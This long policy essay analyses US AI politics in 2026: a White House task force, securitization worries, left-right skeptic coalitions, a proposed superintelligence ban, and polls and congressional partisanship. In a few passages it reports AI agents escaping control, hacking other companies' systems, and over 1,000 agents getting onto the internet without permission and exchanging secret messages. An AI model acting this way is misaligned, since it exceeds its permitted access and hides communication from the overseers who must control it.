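On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no authority from Congress.

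On October 15, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It ordered a report on cyberattacks, biological threats and control of AI models, but discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They did not explain how they would punish it. Clayton may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

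### Leicht's objection

These events are examples of securitization, in which security agencies take over an issue. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 American statements about AI, distinguishes between the language of threats and the language of risks. Threat language names adversaries and supports extraordinary measures, while risk language supports prevention through ordinary regulation. The June order against Fable 5 was an extraordinary measure. McGuire's proposal to test models the way the government tests drugs is ordinary regulation, even though he also wants to keep the technology from an adversary.

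Anton Leicht, a writer on AI politics who has been a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the extraordinary measures are prevailing. In March 2025, he still thought AI's move into national security was not inevitable. By August 2026, in *Locked Down*, he considered it inevitable and was looking for ways to limit the damage.

Leicht describes how the government could gain control over AI without anyone planning it. Officials have little legal authority over AI models, but they let companies know they want a say, and the companies agree because they fear something worse. Once the NSA sees every model first, it can delay one by taking longer over its tests, without formally blocking it. After each scare the government overreaches and then partly retreats, but it keeps some of the new control. Leicht thinks the government could eventually use laws on arms exports and defense production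 to turn a private AI company into something close to a state body, and then use the best AI to monitor everyone else's.

Secrecy makes this hard to reverse. When key information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they are qualified to make decisions, and outsiders can't check the claim. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that could secretly make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and refuse the same access to the Democrats.

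The Fable 5 case fits Leicht's pattern well. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, but Anthropic had made new promises and OpenAI had asked before launching. Leicht's fear that intelligence agencies would take over also seemed more justified in October, when Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge. But two of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force run civilian agencies, and a body with no legal powers falls well short of a lockdown. Some of the secrecy is also reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it, and attackers might learn something from it.

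Leicht acknowledges the dangers. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluators who are better at testing than the NSA, and a modest law soon (he favors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill). He and McGuire agree that Congress should act before a crisis. McGuire fears that a panicked Congress would write bad rules for companies, while Leicht fears that it would give the president too much power, as he thinks it did with the PATRIOT Act after September 11.

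### A coalition against the security agencies

Leicht sees the beginnings of an alliance between safety advocates and boosters, neither of which has much reason to trust a secret process. Safety advocates should worry that the agencies will sacrifice safety to deploy AI quickly, and that outside experts will lose access to decisions. Boosters should worry that officials responsible for preventing disasters will see little benefit in letting people use the technology.

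A similar alliance appeared a month later. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 organizations, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. The signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. The letter argued that the public had a right to know the rules, that Congress needed to see them to write a law, and that secret standards favored the largest companies.

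An alliance of this kind would pull skeptics away from hawks. The two groups can agree on chips because both want the government to restrain companies and China. They are likely to disagree about what the government itself may do in secret, because many skeptics don't share many hawks' trust in the security agencies. Some on the left are already far from the hawks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, argues that talk of an arms race helps justify rushing unreliable AI into military use. Other skeptics fear a catastrophe more than they fear the NSA and would welcome action by anyone. Leicht expects many safety advocates to applaud each new control for this reason.

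In the imaginary Senate described earlier, the testing bill had 55 supporters and needed 60. Suppose its sponsors try to attract hawks by giving the testing to the NSA under classified standards. If they gain ten hawks but lose six skeptics who object to secret government, the bill gets 59 votes and fails. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, already insists that oversight belongs in a civilian agency and not "buried inside the national security apparatus", as Nolan reported.

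Members of the rival coalition agree that the rules should be public, but they disagree about what the rules should require. Adam Thierer of R Street complains that the administration is creating a burdensome licensing regime. ARI wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, which Thierer might like even less. If Trump published the framework, they could soon be on opposite sides.

Hawks and skeptics could avoid the split by putting model reviews into law, since many hawks don't trust presidential discretion either. Those who want a chip ban in law for that reason might want the same for model reviews. The September letter accepts that the government may need to keep some parts of the framework secret, and the Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models if companies could challenge it in court. The law could make the criteria and deadlines public while keeping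 the test questions classified. Congress would still have to choose whether the NSA or a civilian agency runs the tests, and many hawks and skeptics would base their vote on that choice.

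## The skeptics of the right and the left

A testing law would need votes from skeptics whose political traditions rarely work together. On the right, most are populists and religious conservatives who think a rich elite is using AI to remake the lives of ordinary families. On the left, most are progressives and union leaders who expect employers and investors to use AI to take money and power from workers. On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference meant to get Congress to move faster on AI, as Javaid (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*.

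### Hawley's case for the common man

In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, Hawley attacked transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits such as death. He said this ideal "rejects the common man's worth" and that AI also threatened the common man, according to *ICYMI* (2025), from the office of Sen. Josh Hawley. He cited estimates that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years and asked where the new ones would come from, suggesting "Sweeping floors in data centers?" (UnHerd, 2025).

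In a June 2026 article for The Free Press, Senator Josh Hawley called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" and argued that Americans could not leave the choice to investors and engineers in Palo Alto. Tony's Kansas City reprinted the passage in *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026). Hawley cited Festus, Missouri, where hundreds of residents packed a high school gymnasium over a $6 billion data center. The council approved the project, and voters then voted out every incumbent who had supported it, according to Morning Answer Chicago's *Jessica Melugin*. Hawley wants binding rules on where data centers get their power, what households pay for electricity, and how companies protect local water.

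Hawley also relies heavily on lawsuits. According to The Blaze, he proposed in 2025 to give people property rights in their data, make companies liable for using it, and repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most suits over what their users post. This appeals to conservatives who distrust regulators, because a jury decides instead of an agency. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, so they can punish a company whose chatbot harmed a teenager but would be too late to stop an engineered pandemic. The federal testing program that Hawley proposes with Blumenthal would help fill that gap. Melugin, a free-market policy analyst, accepts Hawley's concerns but thinks his solutions depend too much on government.

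Hawley may run for president in 2028. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) describes his focus on children, jobs and electricity bills as a bet that these issues can turn his party against Big Tech.

### Families, faith and "technofeudalism"

Bannon fears "technofeudalism", a future in which wealthy technology companies use AI to control ordinary Americans. The term suggests that people would depend on the owners of AI much as medieval peasants depended on landowners. The American Conservative also counts two more conventional Republicans among the skeptics, Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. It lists families, children and local communities among the group's main concerns.

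Many state Republicans see protecting families and protecting state power as the same cause. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, had just voted for a law protecting children from AI when she learned in 2025 that Congress might override it. She still wanted Texas to regulate lightly, but she told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, "we don't beta-test on our kids".

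The religious objection is to replacing people. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the argument on the right comes down to "man's place in the cosmos". In this view, God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, considers trying to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".

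People can object to AI that replaces humans and still like AI tools. The evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump in May 2025 wanted tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", according to The Christian Post. They did not want to slow the technology down. They could therefore support a ban on superintelligence more easily than a halt to data centers, which medical AI also needs.

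### The Humans First letter

On May 18, 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to make AI companies get government approval before releasing their most powerful models. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organized the letter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Bannon and Steinhauser signed it, along with dozens of pastors and local activists. So did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years, as The Decoder reported in *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

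The signatories wanted an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models. They compared these models to nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and to aircraft, which it certifies. Many of the threats they listed would worry national security hawks, including bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets. But they also used populist language, attacking AI executives as "unelected elites" who experiment on the public.

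At the time, most of the White House wanted light regulation. Even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval, Axios reported. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed two weeks later, provided for some of the testing the signatories wanted but created no power to block a release.

### The left's case

Hawley calls AI a tool, and if he is right, rules about how companies use it may be enough. But the writer Astra Taylor told The New Republic that "you cannot separate the technology from the economics". If she is right, such rules would leave the same owners in charge, and the public would need a share of the profits or some control over the companies.

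In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies, with voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, according to Mollenkamp in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*. The government could then both block harmful decisions and pay dividends to the public. Sanders argued that the public had earned this share because companies built their models from people's writing, art and social media posts.

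Warren's concern with corporate power predates the AI boom. As a presidential candidate in 2019, she proposed breaking up Amazon, Google and Facebook. In 2023, she and Lindsey Graham, a hawkish South Carolina Republican, proposed a federal commission that would license the largest technology platforms. A safety rule that only the biggest AI companies could afford to follow would create a new problem for someone with her view of monopoly.

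Unions want a say in how employers use AI, and they want money for workers who lose their jobs. In September, the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers praised a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that would tax technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net (*Make AI Work for Americans Act*, Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go further and use a tax on large AI companies to create jobs directly. Casar argues the tax would also help offset the tax break companies get when they automate a job (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Leicht, who is not a populist, also thinks the tax code favors spending on AI over hiring people.

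### The data center moratorium

The moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March uses data center construction as leverage for AI regulation. It would block new data centers and upgrades to existing ones until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That law would have to require government approval of AI systems before release, prevent job displacement, and share the economic gains with the public. It would also have to stop data centers from raising electricity prices or worsening climate change, Gizmodo reported.

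Forty-one senators can block most AI regulation today, but under the moratorium that many could block the law that allowed construction to resume, so AI companies would need the skeptics' votes. The pause could also last much longer than its sponsors intend. The sponsors would first need 60 votes to pass the moratorium itself.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on September 23. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had by then all admitted that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. The bill has four main parts:

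- **A permanent ban** on developing or deploying superintelligence, and on any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to it.
- **A temporary pause** on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before they released a model.
- **Penalties** of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
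- **A foreign policy** of seeking treaties and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The definitions are the bill's biggest weakness. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost everything. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define it more broadly to include any system able to "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The precursor traits are broader still. A system would be illegal if it had any one of them, and they include the ability to automate AI research, deceive humans, or help someone design a biological weapon.

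Del Schlangen points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that the bill's sponsors said today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If so, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But a model that understands biology well enough to design new drugs might also help someone design a weapon.

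Even some people who want strict AI rules won't support the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, wants a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Steinhauser praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies, however, endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

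Some on the right also support a halt. Bannon has signed a public letter calling for a global pause on AI that could outsmart humans, according to PR Daily's *The Scoop*. Hawks would like the export controls but not the timing, because the pause would bind American companies before any treaty bound Chinese ones.

### Casar's narrower ban

After the midterm elections, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that the new Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He said the bill might win Republican votes, Reason reported. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

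Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants this too. In September, he proposed a temporary ban on recursive AI as part of a wider bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Casar will have some influence in the new House. His caucus has more than 100 members, and he will meet weekly with the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, according to Birenbaum's *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (2026).

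When the podcast's host asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which mentions RSI once and never defines it. A definition would be hard to write. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a ban on any AI help with research would stop most of their work. A ban on fully automated research would be easy to evade, because a company could have an employee approve each step without reading it. Either version would need inspectors inside the companies, since outsiders cannot see how the companies develop their models.

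Religious conservatives might like a law against AI systems that build their successors. Hawks who favor fast AI development probably would not, because they hope automated research will widen the American lead.

### Where the wings agree, and where they part

The two wings agree most easily about children. In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified before Congress about their 16-year-old son Adam, who had killed himself that April. Matthew Raine told senators that a chatbot had encouraged Adam and offered to write his suicide note. Protecting children requires no new tax or federal department. Congress showed that it could act in 2025, when it passed the Take It Down Act with wide support from both parties. The law bans sharing sexual images, including AI fakes, without the subject's consent.

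Both wings also want communities to be able to refuse data centers. Places in Missouri, North Carolina, Virginia and Rhode Island have banned some or all of them, Mollenkamp reported, and in polls majorities in both parties oppose having one nearby. The two sides also complain about the companies in similar terms. Kremer said a ham sandwich from a street corner faced more regulation than AI, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Casar made a similar comparison with "the average food truck".

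The disagreements are mostly about what government should do next.

| Issue | Skeptics on the right | Skeptics on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and ownership | Hawley rejects federal ownership but is open to taxing AI companies | Sanders wants half of each major company; Casar and Kelly want new taxes |
| Unions | Few mention them, though Hawley is friendlier than most | They want unions to help decide how employers use AI |
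| Climate | They talk about electricity bills and water | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez make climate protection a condition of new construction |
| Enforcement | Courts, states, or Trump himself | A new federal department |

The gap on taxes may be smaller than it looks. Hawley said having big government own Big Tech would bring together "some of the worst people on earth", but he called it "absolutely viable" to make sure AI companies benefit working people. He has also worked with unions. In 2025 he introduced a Teamsters-backed bill to speed up first contracts for newly unionized workers. But few Republicans would follow him, and The American Conservative notes that questions about labor are uncomfortable for almost everyone in the party.

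Enforcement is a harder problem because each side would have to trust the other with a power they both want the government to have. The Humans First letter, the moratorium and the superintelligence ban all call for government approval before companies release powerful models. The letter's signatories asked Trump to require this by executive order, while Sanders and Casar want a cabinet department to do it. If Congress created the department before 2029, Trump would choose its first leader. Progressives would have to trust his choice, and right-wing populists would have to trust a later Democratic president's.

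### Skeptics who think AI is overhyped

Some critics of AI reject the extinction argument. According to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat it as a scam in *The AI Con* (2025). They see a language model as elaborate autocomplete and think warnings about its power distract from real harms such as surveillance and bad working conditions. Others on the left call these warnings "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that AI companies talk about extinction because they need to raise trillions of dollars and so must make their product look revolutionary.

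Phillips replies that the story of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf. Many of the people who warn about AI, such as the governor of the Bank of England, have no AI product to sell. The autocomplete view also fits badly with an incident in 2026, when over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The incident shows that the danger is more than marketing, though it doesn't show that AI could kill everyone.

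People who think AI is overhyped can still oppose it. Hayes (2026) reports in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* that Hanna considers AI "a cudgel against the working class". An employer can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even if the software does the job badly.

Hanna and someone who fears extinction could therefore back the same limits on data centers or the same protections for workers. They would disagree about banning superintelligence, which Hanna's side regards as a fantasy. Hanna's side also has little reason to join hawks on chips, because it sees no point in denying China a technology it considers useless.

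The two groups would also settle for different deals. If a company offers to build its own power plant, lower its neighbors' electricity bills and hire local workers, people who opposed its data center because of costs and jobs may accept, but the deal would give nothing to those who wanted to slow AI down. Many Republicans in the party's large middle already want data centers to pay extra for their power, so companies have an obvious way to divide their opponents.

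### Should safety advocates join the populists?

That danger is part of a dispute among safety advocates, whose main aim is to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Leicht has warned them against building a mass movement. He told ChinaTalk that populists in both parties were looking for visible symbols of what they already cared about, and that AI had become one. He expects them to seize on even a small rise in unemployment. A movement that grew out of populist anger would probably fight harder over jobs and electricity bills than over the testing of frontier models.

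Politicians would also feel pressure to act before they knew what would help. Leicht, in *AI & Politics*, summed up the debate over jobs in 2025 as growing support "for a policy platform that does not yet exist". He expects members of both parties to enter 2027 convinced they have to do something about AI. If he is right, safety advocates need good legislative text more than they need additional supporters.

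Supporters of a movement can use the same prediction against Leicht. He thinks politicians have been avoiding the issue and will act once they see how much voters care, which suggests that public pressure does move Congress. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that populism will grow whatever safety advocates do, so they should help steer it and put up with allies they dislike. Safety advocates also have a practical reason to want voters on their side, because in August 2025 technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to political groups that would target AI skeptics, far more than most advocacy groups could match.

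The post's main historical example is weaker than it looks. It credits a movement with getting "a conservative president" to pass the Civil Rights Act, but Lyndon Johnson, who signed the act in 1964, was a Democrat with an ambitious liberal program. The movement made the issue impossible for Congress to ignore, but the bill had to overcome a filibuster. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, negotiated changes to the text, and 27 Republicans joined 44 Democrats in voting to end debate.

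The record on AI is similar so far. In 2025, Bannon and others angrily contacted Senator Marsha Blackburn's office over her compromise on state AI laws. The compromise collapsed, and the moratorium on those laws soon failed. But they only had to stop a proposal. When many of the same activists asked Trump for a new approval power in 2026, he refused.

Steinhauser has tried both approaches. He runs a safety group and signed the populists' letter, but later declined to endorse Sanders's ban. Other advocates could copy him by joining populists on pre-release approval while staying out of fights over taxes and data centers. Their allies may expect help with those fights in return.

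## What voters want, and whether the issue has become partisan

Safety advocates gain from public anger about AI only if voters specifically want safety rules, and still want them after news coverage declines. Polls from the past year show that large majorities in both parties support such rules. But changing a question's wording can move the results by almost 20 points, and few voters trust either party on AI. The AI issue candidates fought over in November was data centers rather than dangerous models.

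### Large majorities, vague questions

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 adults on September 24–27, 2026. It found that 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74 percent who called it very important. "Guardrails" is easy to agree with because it can mean anything from a company's promise to a federal licensing agency. But almost as many people, 86 percent, supported the more demanding proposal of requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. On the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found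 that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it.

These polls followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so fear may have raised the numbers, but support for rules predates that summer. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of respondents, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65 percent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

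Opinion of AI in general has changed more. Gallup (2026) found that 39 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. Quinnipiac found 53 percent on a similar question. Much of the gap probably arose because Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose. Politicians can therefore cite a reputable poll for or against the claim that most Americans think AI does more harm than good.

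The parties differ more on speed than on rules. In a survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent of adults thought it was developing too slowly, so there is hardly any popular demand for the acceleration Sacks wants.

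### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026, and made them choose between competing policies. It recruited them from online panels that people volunteer to join, which is a less reliable method than random sampling. Still, the comparisons between its questions are useful. These are some results from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026):

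| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required government review of models, or voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| No local data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| No local data centers, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38% to 47% |

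The ban on more powerful AI, which would last until research proved such systems safe, easily beats no regulation but loses badly to mandatory standards. Sanders could cite the first result as evidence that the public supports his superintelligence ban, and his opponents could cite the second as evidence against it. The most likely explanation is that most voters want some kind of control and will accept the mildest version they see as genuine.

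Opposition to data centers is soft in the same way, though it looks overwhelming in simple poll questions. A May Gallup survey found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Quinnipiac's figure rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September. But in the institute's survey, support for an identically worded ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails such as safety requirements and retraining for workers. That alternative did not offer lower electricity bills, and high bills were the most common complaint in the campaign, so an offer that addressed them might win over more people.

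The institute's results also show no sign that presenting safety testing as a national security measure attracts Republican voters. Mandatory safety testing before release had the support of 72 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. When the institute asked about federal national security testing instead, support was 65 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among Democrats. The questions differed in other ways, and with only about 340 Republicans in the sample, some of the difference could be chance. If the security argument helps safety rules in Congress, it does so because of its appeal to senators and lobbyists.

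Barring states from regulating AI was the least popular idea in the survey, with support from only 16 percent of voters and 20 percent of Republicans. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

### Safety or staying ahead of China

Most polls let people support both AI safety and staying ahead of China. In the Quinnipiac survey, 81 percent put safety before innovation and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). At least half the respondents must have held both views, since the two figures add up to 150 percent. Claims Journal notes that it is therefore unclear which goal they would give up.

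A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 came closer to forcing a choice. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara 2025) reports that eight in ten favored a careful approach to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But the question did not mention that being careful might let China overtake the United States, as AI boosters claim. Someone who thinks America can be careful and stay ahead could easily have chosen the careful approach.

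Respondents to the September survey on the speed of AI development also rated several government priorities. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. Republicans cared more about China than Democrats did, and Democrats cared more about the environment. Together with the Fox poll, these results make it likely that most voters would choose safety over competition with China if the two conflicted mildly. A poll cannot show what they would do if a Chinese company released a much better model than any American one.

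Voters can support chip controls without making that choice, because the country can deny China chips without slowing its own companies. The 2026 Reagan National Defense Survey found 57 percent in favor of strictly limiting sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China and 36 percent against, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Asked about the main goal of chip trade policy, 64 percent chose preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI and 24 percent chose letting American firms sell abroad. Mentioning the military made the margin much wider. Banks then said that "over 60 per cent" opposed sending China the best chips, which fits the result on goals better than the one on sales.

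The Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) drew on interviews from the days after the midterms, and its advisory board includes scholars from AEI and the Hudson Institute. But an independently designed survey would probably find a majority too. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, majorities of both parties supported export controls on AI, with 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats in favor. That 11-point gap was the widest between the parties on any question. Like Hawley and Warren, most voters seem to want AI restrained at home and withheld from rivals abroad.

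### What happens when a party takes a side

Opinion on a new issue can change quickly when party leaders tell their supporters what to think. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare plan and told some of them which party supported it. Liberals backed the strict plan if Democrats did, and conservatives backed the generous one if Republicans did. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Mullinix (2016) asked people about tax cuts or an education bill and found that their support depended on both party endorsements and how much the issue mattered to them personally.

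Comparable experiments on AI policy are hard to find, but Trump's "hoax" remarks in mid-September provide a rough test of whether his supporters adopt his views on AI. Ten days later, 54 percent of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without his remarks, and some Republicans surely never heard them. Still, a majority would not have disagreed with him so soon if his supporters simply adopted his views.

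One reason may be that neither party has made the issue its own. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of those who identify with a party thought their own side would handle AI better. This is an opportunity for a bipartisan law, but it may not last. When Democrats take over Congress in January, any AI bill that advances will be associated with Democratic committee chairs, and Republican voters may start to see regulation as a Democratic cause. This effect will be weaker if well-known Republicans sponsor the bill and Trump signs it.

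### Three counts of Congress

Several people have tried to measure how partisan AI has become in Congress, and they disagree. Newsweek rated every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five topics, using votes and public statements. The parties' average scores were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, found a much deeper split in June 2026. She gave each of about 255 members of Congress a single label based on their statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent in each party took the view more typical of the other.

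A volunteer used AI models to make a third count. Anthropic's Claude searched for each member's statements, and an OpenAI model then scored how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Roughly 20 members took it seriously, with no clear difference between the parties. But most of the members who scored highest on concern about a threat to humanity as a whole were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk about AI only as a race with China.

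These results conflict less than they seem to, because the counts measured different things. People who believe AGI is coming can still disagree about policy. A Republican who expects it may conclude that America must build it first, while a Democrat who expects it may want to stop it.

The difference between Newsweek and NOTUS has more to do with how they turned opinions into scores or labels. Mathur counted support for easier energy and construction permits as a positive view of AI, so her labels partly measured the dispute over data centers, where Newsweek also found a wide gap. Labels also make small differences look larger. Suppose the average Republican scores 3.1 on each of Newsweek's other four topics and the average Democrat scores 2.9. Adding data centers brings their overall averages to 3.2 and 2.7. If scores above 3 count as positive and scores below 3 as critical, the average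 Republican is labeled positive and the average Democrat critical, though they nearly agree on four of the five topics. Mathur had a "mixed" category, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Newsweek's method may exaggerate agreement instead. Mathur found enough material to sort only about half of Congress, and the volunteer's search found nothing substantial for 151 members. Newsweek scored everyone, so it must have rated many members on little evidence. If those members got middling scores, they would bring the party averages closer together. An average can also hide a party's internal divisions, since Hawley's score and a committed AI booster's would cancel each other out.

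Mathur's correspondence with congressional offices may be more revealing than her totals. When she emailed members to check her labels, several anxious Democratic press aides replied that they did not want their bosses called critical of AI. She moved about a dozen members to the mixed group. Representative Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that AI could leave "a revolution on our hands", but after her email he also praised its "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted a more positive label. At least in June, Republicans were comfortable supporting AI, while many Democrats were nervous about opposing it.

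Coalitions depend less on general attitudes than on positions on a particular bill. Congress passed the Take It Down Act with only two dissenting votes in the House while Mathur's two camps were forming. A member she would call positive could still vote for testing, and some members she would call critical would vote against a ban. But party leaders probably choose which bills to bring to the floor based on general attitudes, which helps explain why mandatory testing can have the support of voters in both parties without becoming law.

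### Other countries' parliaments

The party split in Congress also appears in other countries. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to find the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to classify each speaker's fears, hopes and proposals, and they checked its classifications against those of human readers. Of the proposals, 55 percent were for investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 22 percent for regulating or restricting it, 21 percent for training, and only about 2 percent for compensating workers who lost out.

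Parties on the right mostly described AI as an opportunity, while those on the radical left overwhelmingly described it as a threat. Social democrats spoke of opportunity and threat about equally but still leaned toward investment. Republicans who praise AI and progressives who attack it therefore resemble their counterparts abroad. Speakers in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany were among those who leaned most strongly toward opportunity.

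The American populist right looks unusual. Chueri and Törnberg expected that radical right parties might campaign on workers' fear of automation, since workers at risk from it are more likely to vote for them. Instead, these parties sounded much like ordinary conservatives and talked about national strength and competitiveness. Hawley and Bannon have taken up a cause that their counterparts elsewhere have mostly ignored. The right-wing half of the American skeptics' coalition might therefore be fragile, because it depends on a few prominent people rather than an established party tradition.

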